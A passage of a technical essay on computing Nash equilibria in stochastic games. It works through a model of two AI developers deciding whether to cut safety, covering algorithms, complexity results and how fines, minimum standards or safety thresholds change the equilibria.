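Value iteration can be adapted to this game by solving for a Nash equilibrium in each state on every sweep, instead of taking a maximum. If all values start at 0, the first sweep solves the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both developers therefore cut, and the values of Open and Restricted become (1, 0). Cutting remains the only equilibrium in the next two sweeps, which give (1.54, 0.09) and (1.864, 0.212).

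As long as both developers cut, each sweep replaces L with 1 + 0.45L, so L rises from 0 towards a limit of 1.82. Cutting is the better choice whatever the rival does until L exceeds 1/0.18, or 5.56. The developers therefore cut in every sweep, and the values converge to the cutting equilibrium.

If the calculation starts from the complying values, 30 for Open and 14.21 for Restricted, it stays there. It also converges to them from a guess of 12 for Open and 0 for Restricted. Under that guess, a developer that cuts would lose 0.16 (2 − 2.16) against a complier and more against a cutter, so both comply. Each sweep then changes L, the gap between the two values, to 3 + 0.81L, so L rises from 12 towards 15.79 and the values converge to the complying equilibrium.

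*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes Shapley's iteration as backward induction from the edge of an infinite horizon. This fits here too, because k sweeps starting from 0 solve a game that lasts exactly k periods.

In the last of these periods, a restriction would not reduce either developer's payoff, so both cut. In the period before, they know that both will cut next time whatever happens now, so the loss from a restriction is too small to justify complying. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Even with a thousand periods, cutting whenever the state is Open is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, but the endless game also has one in which both always comply. In the planner's problem, by contrast, the solutions of the finite versions approach the only solution of the endless one.

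A starting guess therefore works like a final payoff, so a modeller has to justify it like any other assumption. The three-period calculation in *The Power Game* starts from zero, so a lead has no value once the last period is over. The draft acknowledges that its endless game may have several equilibria and calls the choice among them an economic problem. If a calculation that starts from zero predicts a race, the modeller should also try starting values that make restraint worthwhile.

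### Where the contraction proof breaks down

Shapley's proof relied on every zero-sum matrix game having a single value, and on that value changing by no more than the entries do. A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose the guessed values for both developers are 8 for Open and 0 for Restricted. A developer then gains 0.56 by cutting if its rival complies, but loses 0.44 by cutting if its rival cuts, so each does best by doing the opposite of the other. This gives three equilibria. The new value of Open for A is 10.76 if A cuts and B complies, 5.76 if they switch roles, and 7.71 if both mix. A sweep therefore needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium.

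Even a fair and consistent rule for selecting equilibria doesn't restore the contraction. Suppose each sweep selects the equilibrium that treats the developers alike. One calculation starts from values of 18.5 for Open and 8.8 for Restricted, and another starts from 18.7 and 8.8. After one sweep, the two values for Open are about 18.44 and 18.79. The distance between the calculations has grown from 0.2 to 0.34, whereas a contraction at δ = 0.9 would have reduced it to 0.18 or less.

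The rival's response causes this growth. When the value of Open is slightly higher, a developer is indifferent between cutting and complying only if its rival is more likely to comply, so the equilibrium chance of cutting falls from 0.254 in the first calculation to 0.218 in the second. This lower chance raises the value of Open further. The first calculation eventually reaches the cutting equilibrium and the second reaches the complying one, so value iteration moves away from the mixed equilibrium on both sides.

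*Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) notes that the best-response mapping in general-sum games is not a contraction. Fink's proof uses a contraction only in its first step, where the rivals' strategies are fixed.

### When complying is an equilibrium

The complying equilibrium exists only if developers are patient enough and restrictions last long enough. Let r be the probability that deployment resumes after a period in Restricted. If both developers comply, a restriction costs each of them 3 per period for as long as it lasts, so

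L = 3/(1 − δ(1 − r)).

Cutting once gains 2 immediately and raises the chance of this loss by 0.2 from the next period onward. Complying is therefore an equilibrium if 0.2δL is at least 2, or

δ ≥ 2/(2.6 − 2r).

If the recovery probability r is 0.1, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.833. If δ is 0.9, r can be at most 0.189, which means restrictions must last at least 5.3 periods on average. Even if a restriction were permanent (r = 0), δ would have to be at least 0.769. If r is 0.3 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

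Both developers must meet the cutoff. If A's discount factor is 0.9 but B's is 0.8, B would gain 2 by cutting and lose only about 1.71 from the added risk. Fink's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, but it can't be the one in which both always comply.

Cutting, unlike complying, is always an equilibrium. If both developers cut, L is 1/(1 − δ(0.6 − r)), and cutting is an equilibrium if δ(0.8 − r) is at most 1, which always holds. More patience or longer restrictions can therefore create the complying equilibrium, along with the mixed one, but cannot eliminate the cutting equilibrium. Below the cutoff, cutting is the only stationary equilibrium.

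### Calculations that never settle

In the calculations above, value iteration converged to an equilibrium. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) construct a two-player game where value iteration cannot find the only stationary equilibrium. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 decides in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other. The discount factor δ is 0.75.

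| State and action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back so that it can earn 3 again. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending and prefers to keep. Player 2 then prefers to keep as well, since it would earn nothing in state 1. Once player 2 keeps, player 1 wants to send again, because it then earns 3 in every period in state 2. No pair of fixed actions is therefore stable, and in the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

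Value iteration chooses between actions by comparing each one's total present and discounted future payoff. At the equilibrium, keeping and sending both give player 1 a total of 4, so player 1 may mix them, but the tie does not determine the probabilities. Player 1 must send with probability 2/3 because only that probability makes player 2 indifferent.

A small change to the game shows that the totals do not contain the missing information. Suppose player 2 receives an extra 0.25 whenever player 1 keeps in state 1 and whenever player 2 sends in state 2. Player 1 now sends with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, but every total for both players stays the same. A rule based only on the totals would return the same probabilities for both games, so it would be wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a counterpart.

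They also prove that value iteration from 0 never converges to the equilibrium values in the original game, whichever equilibrium each sweep selects. From the second sweep on, the chosen actions repeat every five sweeps. In the order in which the players would carry them out, the actions are:

| Period in the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep |
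| 2 | keep | keep |
| 3 | keep | send |
| 4 | send | send |
| 5 | send | keep |

In a cyclic equilibrium, the players rotate through a fixed schedule of stationary strategies, and no player can gain by departing from it at any point. The players must track the same date, because the right action depends on the date as well as the state. The schedule does not depend on anyone's past behaviour, so it involves no punishment.

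The two-developer example has a cyclic equilibrium too. Suppose value iteration starts with the guess that Open is worth 8 to A and 5 to B, and that Restricted is worth 0 to both. B has so little to lose that it cuts whatever A does. A has more to lose, so it complies when B cuts. This sweep reverses their positions, and they swap again with each later sweep. In the limit, they take turns cutting whenever deployment is open. Open is worth about 14.3 to the developer whose turn it is to cut and 11.4 to the other. The developer that complies earns nothing in that period, but cutting too would make a restriction more likely and put its next turn at risk.

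Policy iteration can cycle as well. If A starts by always complying and B by always cutting, Open is worth 0 to A and 25.68 to B. Solving the game in Open with these values makes A switch to cutting, because it has nothing to lose, and B switch to complying, because it now has a valuable business to protect. The next iteration reverses the roles again, and the cycle never ends. The cause is the same as in the regulator's game. Unlike the schedule in which the developers take turns, this cycle is not an equilibrium.

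Zinkevich and colleagues tested how common these failures are by running value iteration on randomly generated games. When players took turns, it usually reached a stationary equilibrium. Nearly half of the exceptions had no stationary equilibrium without mixed actions, while the others had one that value iteration did not find. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99 per cent of all the turn-taking games. Failures were more common when players moved simultaneously. In 26 per cent of the simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the variants they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium.

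If the calculation does settle, the resulting strategies form an approximate equilibrium, although there may be others. If the last sweep changed no value by more than c, no player can gain more than δc/(1 − δ) by deviating from these strategies. The multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is the same as in the stopping rule for a planner. *The Power Game* goes too far when it describes its endless game as "directly computable" by value iteration or policy iteration, because Fink's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but not that either method will find it.

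### How hard the general problem is

A better algorithm might avoid these cycles, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can find stationary equilibria quickly in all general-sum games. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which is defined through a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle is a huge network of points connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Two short programs calculate the points before and after any given point. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends.

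Such a point must exist because the given path cannot go on forever in a finite network, and it cannot loop back on itself when no point has two arrows in. But labels of 100 binary digits allow about 10³⁰ points, and following the path could mean visiting a large share of them. PPAD is the class of problems that a fast procedure can translate into this puzzle. A PPAD-complete problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would therefore give one for every problem in the class, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

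*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* concludes that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with any finite number of players who move simultaneously. To show that the problem is in PPAD, the paper divides the space of all strategies into tiny cells and defines a path from cell to cell that can end only at an approximate equilibrium. The problem is PPAD-hard because a game with one state and a discount factor of 0 is an ordinary one-period game, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete.

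In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) report that they could not verify one step in the earlier paper's proof that the problem belongs to PPAD. They give their own proof for stationary Nash equilibria, for discount factors not too close to 1 and accuracy not too fine relative to the size of the game. They also show that the problem stays PPAD-hard when players take turns, for any fixed discount factor of at least ½. The hardness result is more surprising, because a turn-based game with a single state is trivial. Their construction needs more players as the game grows, but each player controls only one state.

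*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding strategies that are approximately in equilibrium from every state is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a discount factor of ½ and a required accuracy that is a fixed constant. If the strategies need to be approximately in equilibrium only on average over the starting states, hardness at constant accuracy depends on an unproven conjecture known as "PCP for PPAD". Without the conjecture, the paper proves hardness only when the required accuracy becomes finer as the number of states grows.

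For a fixed discount factor, value iteration approximates the solution of a turn-based zero-sum game in polynomial time, but these results show that general-sum games remain hard to solve even with a discount factor of ½. Adding a mediator who recommends actions doesn't remove the difficulty. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws all players' actions from a joint distribution, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly in a one-period game. But in a turn-based stochastic game, only one player chooses at a time, so the mediator has nothing to coordinate and the hardness result for Nash equilibria carries over.

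*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the result to two-player games in which both players affect the payoffs but only one affects the transitions. A model of AI developers would have this structure if only the larger developer's incidents could lead to a restriction. Computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete even with a fixed discount factor and two actions per player.

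Much of the difficulty comes from requiring strategies to be stationary. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if strategies may also depend on the date, working backwards from a distant final period finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. If values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, about ln(1/ε)/(1 − δ) periods are enough for an accuracy of ε, or 46 periods for an accuracy of 0.01 at δ = 0.9. Jin and colleagues obtain a similar result for Nash equilibria when players take turns. However, this method requires an assumption about what happens at the end. In the two-developer example, working backwards from final values of zero finds only the cutting equilibrium.

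PPAD-hardness concerns the worst cases as games grow larger, so a particular small model can still be solved, as the two-developer example was with only a quadratic equation. It differs from NP-hardness, which typically arises when a solution may not exist. Here, a solution always exists and is easy to check. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* concludes that NP-hardness is very unlikely, since it would imply that the classes NP and co-NP are equal.

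A policy analyst often wants to know whether a particular kind of equilibrium exists, which can be harder than finding any equilibrium. The same paper cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that deciding whether a stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including all problems in NP and PPAD.

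### Special classes where the guarantees return

Value iteration works again if all players receive the same payoff. If A and B split their joint profit equally, for example, they face the planner's problem, which has only one solution. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a common-payoff game can still have several equally good combinations of actions, and that the optimal values don't determine which one the players should choose. If two laboratories need to adopt the same incident-reporting format and two formats are equally good, they may choose different ones.

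Some zero-sum games with more than two players also have a contracting update. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) studies players in a network, where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate contests with its neighbours. If the network is a star, with one central player linked to all the others, value iteration finds a stationary equilibrium efficiently for a fixed discount factor. An inspector who monitors several firms could fit this pattern if the firms did not affect one another. The paper shows that computing a stationary equilibrium is intractable for networks of other shapes.

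Jin and colleagues identify a class of general-sum games in which players take turns and each player receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls. If each player's rewards also all have the same sign, an equilibrium without mixed actions always exists, and players can find it in polynomial time by switching one after another to approximately best replies. Finding an equilibrium is also tractable in any turn-based game if the number of states is fixed. Competing AI developers rarely meet the condition on rewards, because each developer's profit usually depends on what its rivals release.

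## Methods for computing equilibria between rivals

For most models of rival AI developers, value iteration is not guaranteed to work. A modeller can still run an iterative algorithm and make smaller updates if it cycles. Homotopy methods are more reliable but usually find one equilibrium at a time. If the state can only move in one direction, backward recursion can find every stationary equilibrium.

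### The Pakes–McGuire algorithm and damping

Pakes and McGuire published their algorithm in 1994 for industries in which firms invest, enter and leave. It needs the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factors, plus a starting guess for each firm's values and strategy. Each iteration has three steps:

1. In every state, hold the rivals' strategies fixed at those from the previous iteration.
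2. Find each firm's best action, using the previous values for the next state.
3. Record that action as the firm's new strategy and its total as the firm's new value.

The algorithm stops when the values and strategies barely change between iterations. No step requires solving for a Nash equilibrium, so each iteration takes little computation even with many states. A later, stochastic version saves more time by updating only the states that simulated play reaches.

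The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, quote a standard survey in which Doraszelski and Pakes (2007) acknowledge this, *A Framework for Applied Dynamic Analysis in IO*. They also cite Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, whose iterations often oscillated in a model of competing video game consoles.

The two-developer example can oscillate too. Suppose each developer values Open at 8 and Restricted at 0, and expects its rival to comply. Cutting gains 2 now and loses 0.18 × 8 = 1.44 later, so both switch to cutting. Each now expects its rival to cut, so the immediate gain from cutting falls to 1 while the expected loss rises to 1.81, and both switch back to complying. They keep switching together forever, and the computed value of Open alternates between about 14.3 and 11.4. These are the values from the cyclic equilibrium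 in which the developers take turns cutting. Here, each developer's calculation assumes that its rival will do the opposite, but both always make the same choice.

The usual remedy is damping, which moves each strategy only part of the way towards the best reply:

new strategy = (1 − w) × old strategy + w × best reply,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Damping stops the cycle in the example, but the weight determines where the calculation ends. From the same starting guess, w = 0.5 leads to the equilibrium in which both cut, and w = 0.1 leads to the one in which both comply. With the smaller weight, each developer's estimate of its future income has time to rise before its rival is likely to cut. A modeller who tried only one weight could mistake a numerical setting for a finding about AI developers.

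Algorithms that are sure to converge from a starting point near a solution typically need a very large table approximating how every equilibrium equation responds to every unknown. Simple iteration doesn't need this table, but it may not converge. *Imposing equilibrium restrictions in the estimation of dynamic discrete games* (Aguirregabiria and Marcoux, 2021) discusses this trade-off for economists who estimate such games from data.

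### Following a path from an easy game

A homotopy method starts from a game with an obvious solution and gradually changes it into the game of interest, adjusting the solution along the way. For a one-period game G, *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) describes a simple version in which the starting game G₀ gives every player 1 for its first action and 0 for any other, whatever the other players do. The intermediate games are (1 − t)G₀ + tG, with t = 0 at the start and t = 1 at the end.

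The solver takes a small step along the path of equilibria, adjusts the new point to reduce its error in the equilibrium equations, and repeats. It follows the path even where t falls, because a path can turn back before reaching t = 1.

Herings and Peeters extended a related method, Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure, to stochastic games in 2004. The modeller supplies a prior, a guess about each player's strategy. At stage t, each player acts as if its rivals follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their actual strategies with probability t. At t = 0, each player therefore faces a Markov decision process, which policy iteration can solve.

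In the two-developer example, suppose the prior gives each developer a 50 per cent chance of cutting in Open. Each developer's best reply is to cut, because 50 per cent is above the 24 per cent at which it is indifferent. As t rises, the rival's actual strategy, which is to cut, gets more weight, so cutting remains the best reply and the path ends with both developers cutting. Any prior below 24 per cent leads to the complying equilibrium.

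The linear procedure is guaranteed to converge only for generic games, which exclude some exceptional combinations of payoffs and probabilities. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, by Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, adds a logarithmic penalty to each player's payoff. The penalty is proportional to (1 − t) and grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, so every action keeps some probability until the penalty disappears at t = 1. This makes the path smooth, and the procedure is guaranteed to converge for every finite discounted stochastic game. *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria* (2022) also uses a logarithmic term, and lets the modeller start from any stationary strategies.

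These guarantees are consistent with the hardness results for general-sum games, because the path may be extremely long. In practice, rounding errors or too large a step can also put the solver on the wrong path.

sGameSolver, a free Python package, implements logarithmic tracing. The user enters the game, chooses a homotopy and runs the solver. In the documentation's example, a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions each takes 247 steps and 15 seconds. The solver can get stuck in a loop, and sGameSolver's *Interacting with the solver* recommends storing the path to help detect this.

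The package also offers a homotopy based on quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the action's current payoff plus its discounted future payoff. At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows, the players' choices approach best replies. According to the documentation, this homotopy is more robust, but logarithmic tracing is better suited to finding several equilibria because the user can vary the prior. In the two-developer example, the quantal response path starts with each developer cutting half the time and ends with both always cutting.

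A search that varies the prior can still miss equilibria. If both developers share a prior drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 24 per cent of runs find the complying equilibrium and 76 per cent find the cutting one. These percentages don't measure how likely real developers are to comply. Almost no run finds the mixed equilibrium, since the prior would have to match it exactly. sGameSolver's *Log Tracing* gives the same warning about unstable equilibria in general.

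sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* explains how to find some of the missing ones. Almost every game has an odd number of equilibria. Typically, one is connected to the start of the path and the others are connected to each other in pairs. With a prior of 50 per cent, the start leads to the cutting equilibrium, so the other two must be connected. The modeller can start at the complying equilibrium and follow the path backwards. In the linear version, t falls from 1 to 0.52, where the developers become indifferent. The path then turns, and t rises back to 1 as each developer's probability of cutting rises from 0 to 0.24, which is the mixed equilibrium.

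*A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2010) recommends homotopy especially for games with several equilibria. Iskhakov and colleagues show the method's limits with a model of two firms that invest in cheaper technology. When random variation in investment costs is large, the model has one equilibrium. As the variation shrinks, the path that homotopy follows from that equilibrium branches repeatedly, and new equilibria appear on separate paths that the method never reaches.

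### Backward recursion when the state moves one way

Some games have a natural order that makes it possible to find every equilibrium. In a patent race, for example, a firm's knowledge can grow or stay the same but never fall. Iskhakov and colleagues call such games directional. In a directional game, the states can be sorted into ordered groups so that play never returns to an earlier group, whatever strategies the players use. Play may stay in a group for any number of periods.

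Their method, state recursion, has three steps:

1. Find the equilibria of the last group, which play never leaves, and select one.
2. Move back one group and find its equilibria, using the values already calculated for later groups.
3. Repeat until the first group is solved.

Unlike backward induction over time, state recursion doesn't need a final period or a guess about the game's value at the end. It finishes after a known number of steps if the modeller can solve each group of states. The console model that Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta had trouble with is directional because the number of customers who have bought a console never falls, so state recursion could have solved it.

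A model based on AI capability levels can be solved by backward recursion if developers never lose capability and the model has a highest level. The capability gap in *The Power Game* can move in both directions, because a laboratory can fall behind and catch up again. The game's three-period version can still be solved by backward recursion because the number of periods left only falls.

The two-developer example also violates the one-way order, because the game can return from Restricted to Open. Each state's value depends on the other's, so the modeller can't solve either one first. If restrictions were permanent, Restricted would be worth 0 and the modeller could solve Open separately, which would give three equilibria, with Open worth 30, 8.47 or 2.17.

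To keep temporary restrictions, the modeller can put Open and Restricted in one group and solve them together. State recursion then helps only if something else in the model moves one way. Suppose AI technology passes from a first generation to a final one with probability 0.2 in each period, whatever the developers do. Both generations have the payoffs and incident probabilities of the original example, and a restriction can carry over from one to the next. The final generation is the original game, with its three equilibria. Solving the first generation for each of them gives:

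| Final generation | Possible equilibria in the first generation |
|---|---|
| Both comply | Both comply |
| Both mix | Both comply, both mix or both cut |
| Both cut | Both cut |

The game has five stationary equilibria. If the developers expect to comply in the final generation, each has so much to protect that complying in the first generation is its best reply to anything the rival does.

Recursive lexicographical search automates this enumeration. It numbers the equilibria in each group and works through the possible combinations in order, like an odometer. After each change, it recalculates only the affected groups. It finds every stationary equilibrium if there are finitely many and the modeller has a method for finding all the equilibria within each group. If the method finds only some of them, the search may still find many equilibria of the whole game.

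The number of equilibria can be enormous. In Iskhakov and colleagues' investment model, each group has one, three or five equilibria when the firms move simultaneously. With three possible cost levels, the whole game has 127 equilibria, which a laptop found in 0.008 seconds. With four levels it has 46,707, found in a third of a second, and with five it has about 193 million, found in 45 minutes. When the firms take turns investing and technology improves in every period, the game with five cost levels has only one equilibrium.

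### What learning algorithms converge to

A modeller can also simulate developers that learn from experience. In an actor–critic algorithm, each learner estimates the value of its actions from the payoffs it receives and gradually shifts towards the better ones. The inputs are the game, the starting strategies, the learning rates and the amount of exploration, meaning how much the learners keep trying actions that look worse. Learning can end at an equilibrium, cycle or become chaotic.

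Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study learners whose value estimates adjust much faster than their strategies. They prove that without exploration, learning is never drawn towards an equilibrium in which every player randomizes over all its actions. With enough exploration, learning can settle at a point where they all do so, with action probabilities that follow the quantal response formula with λ = 1/η, where η is the strength of exploration. This point is generally not an exact equilibrium of the original game, because players still sometimes choose inferior actions.

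One of their examples closely resembles the two-developer game. In a prosperous state, each player can pay a cost of 1 to give the other a benefit of 5. Any failure to cooperate moves the game to a degraded state in which both earn nothing, and the game returns to the prosperous state with probability 0.05 per period. Geng and colleagues analyse four levels of exploration at a discount factor of 0.9. Solving their equilibrium condition for these levels gives the following stable outcomes:

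| Exploration (η) | Chance of cooperating in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost 100% |
| 1.5 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 52% or almost 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

When the exploration level η is 0.5, the starting strategies determine which outcome the players reach. When η is 1.5, they always end up cooperating, because exploration weakens even a strong habit of defecting enough for both to learn that staying in the prosperous state is valuable. Too much exploration makes their choices close to random. Cooperation also depends on patience. With a discount factor of 0.5 and η = 1, the only outcome is one in which the players cooperate with a probability of 31 per cent.

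The benefit of moderate exploration doesn't carry over to the two-developer example. When Geng and colleagues' players choose at random, cooperating is worth slightly more than defecting at a discount factor of 0.9. But when developers A and B choose at random, cutting is worth 0.41 more than complying, so at every level of exploration there is an outcome in which both cut more than half the time. The outcome in which they mostly comply has already disappeared at an η of 0.3. Exploration can favour either restraint or racing, depending on the payoffs and on how restrictions work.

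sGameSolver's *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* shows how to stop the quantal response path at chosen values of λ. A modeller can use this to calculate such outcomes without simulating the learning.

### Checking a candidate equilibrium

Whichever method produced the strategies, the modeller can test them directly:

1. Calculate each developer's value in every state when everyone follows the candidate strategies.
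2. Hold the rivals' strategies fixed and use policy iteration to find the developer's best reply and its values.
3. Subtract the first set of values from the second. Report the largest difference across all developers and states, in the units of the payoffs and as a share of the developer's value.
4. Repeat the whole calculation from different starting values, priors and damping weights.
5. Report every distinct equilibrium found, along with any runs that cycled or failed.

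The most that any developer could gain by deviating from a candidate set of stationary strategies is zero only if the set is an exact equilibrium. Checking deviations to other stationary strategies is enough, because a developer gains nothing by tracking history that its rivals ignore.

The second step should allow the developer to deviate in every period. In the earlier case where both always comply but B's discount factor is 0.8, B would gain only 0.29 by cutting once but 0.91 by cutting whenever deployment is open. Checking one deviation at a time is enough to reject the candidate, but it understates how far the candidate is from equilibrium.

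A small gain from switching strategy doesn't mean that an exact equilibrium with similar strategies or payoffs is nearby. If both developers cut with probability 0.2 and δ = 0.9, Open is worth 20.02 to each. A developer's best reply is to comply every time, which raises its value to 20.18, a gain of only 0.8 per cent. But if both always complied, Open would be worth 30 to each. The modeller should therefore run the calculation again with a stricter stopping rule and check whether the strategies change.

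Varying the starting point can reveal additional equilibria but can't prove that the list is complete. In the two-developer example, the modeller can prove that the three stationary equilibria already found are the only ones, because a developer mixes only if its rival mixes too. In a larger model without a one-way order, the modeller will usually have only the equilibria that the runs happened to find.

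## Adding a shared safety standard to the game

Suppose the regulator in the two-developer example lifts restrictions sooner, so that the probability of returning from Restricted to Open is 0.5 instead of 0.1. A restriction then lasts two periods on average instead of ten. Everything else stays the same, including δ = 0.9.

Restricted is now worth 9/11 of Open, whatever the developers do. If both always comply, Open is worth 30 and Restricted 24.55, so a restriction costs each developer only 5.45. Cutting once yields

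5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 24.55) = 31.02,

which is more than 30, so mutual compliance is no longer an equilibrium. Cutting is the best reply to every stationary strategy the rival could choose. Mutual cutting is therefore the only stationary equilibrium, and it makes Open worth 6.04. Each developer would earn about five times as much if both complied.

A modeller can add a shared safety standard to this game by removing the option to cut safety, penalising violations, including a safety threshold in the state, or letting developers remember violations and retaliate.

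### Removing actions below a minimum

If the standard removes cutting from both developers' actions, neither has a choice to make in Open, and each earns 30. That is 23.96 more than each earns when both cut. Because this version of the game assumes perfect enforcement, we can't use it to tell whether developers would comply.

If the standard instead binds only A, B cuts in every period of open deployment and earns 37.67, while A earns nothing. A's compliance halves the probability of an incident, from 0.4 to 0.2 per period.

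A company's own safety policy is a one-sided minimum of this kind. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes this clause as evidence that OpenAI worries about a race. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A's payoff of zero shows why a company might want such an exception. To represent either company's policy, the state must include who leads and by how much.

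A law can impose the minimum safety standard on every developer. Felstead's example is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets evaluation, mitigation and reporting requirements for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

A minimum safety standard can also reduce safety if it covers only part of the supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general-purpose developer whose system a specialist adapts for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two firms are partners who share revenue, and they play the game once.

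In the simplest version, the general-purpose developer brings the system to a safety level x at a cost of x². The specialist raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)², and the finished product earns y. If the firms split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

y/2 − x² for the general-purpose developer and
y/2 − (y − x)² for the specialist.

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

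Suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The general-purpose developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist will provide the full 0.49 itself. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.005, so it doesn't abandon the product. The general-purpose developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing.

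Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety only if it is set below the unregulated level, and that for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some such minimum does. They also report a numerical case with three specialists, in which a minimum for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three uses.

Regulating both firms avoids the problem. If the law requires a level of 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms couldn't achieve this through an informal promise, because once the general-purpose developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. Both firms might ask for the law because it makes the promise credible.

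This mechanism works only if one firm moves first and leaves work for the other. Developers A and B move simultaneously, and neither can do the other's safety work, so the result doesn't apply to them. It is relevant to a model that includes both AI developers and the companies that build on their systems.

### Charging for violations

Most laws penalize violations without making them impossible, so the modeller subtracts an expected penalty F from a developer's stage payoff each time the developer cuts. F is the probability that inspectors detect the violation multiplied by the fine.

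When both developers comply, cutting once brings a net gain of 1.02 before the penalty F, so compliance becomes an equilibrium when F reaches 1.02. When both cut, each earns 1 − F per period of open deployment. Once F exceeds 1, this is a loss, so either developer would rather comply and earn nothing, and mutual cutting is no longer an equilibrium.

| Expected penalty F | Stationary equilibria |
|---|---|
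| Below 1 | Both always cut |
| Between 1 and 1.02 | One always cuts and the other complies, or both mix |
| Between 1.02 and 1.08 | Both always comply, or both mix |
| Above 1.08 | Both always comply |

An expected fine of 1.02 therefore makes compliance possible but still leaves equilibria in which both developers sometimes violate the standard. Above 1.08, complying is the best reply to every stationary strategy, so the outcome no longer depends on what the developers expect of each other. If inspectors detect one violation in ten, the fine itself must exceed 10.8, which is more than three periods' income from compliance.

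Inspections alone leave F at zero if nobody imposes a fine. This describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models;
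- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Under its text, the four steps could still become law. A law would raise F for a company that skipped its audits, but, as Gan points out, each company would still choose its own speed. In the example, the modeller would have to decide whether "cut" means skipping the audits or deploying sooner, since the accord covers only the first.

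### Writing a safety threshold into the state

A standard can also depend on how dangerous the current systems are. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold marks the level above which a disaster becomes possible. A regulator could use a similar threshold as a rule, allowing developers to deploy only while their capabilities stay below it. The state then includes capability and the threshold, and the available actions depend on both.

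Several proposals have this form. Felstead lists ways laboratories could cooperate, including an agreement to pause when certain safety thresholds are breached, and cites Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing. Gan describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

In the example, the rule would govern when deployment resumes. Currently, a restriction ends with probability 0.5 per period, regardless of what the developers have done to fix the problem. If the regulator instead required them to pass a safety test before resuming deployment, and passing took at least 5.3 periods on average, mutual compliance would again be an equilibrium. No fine would be necessary, because the lost income would deter cutting.

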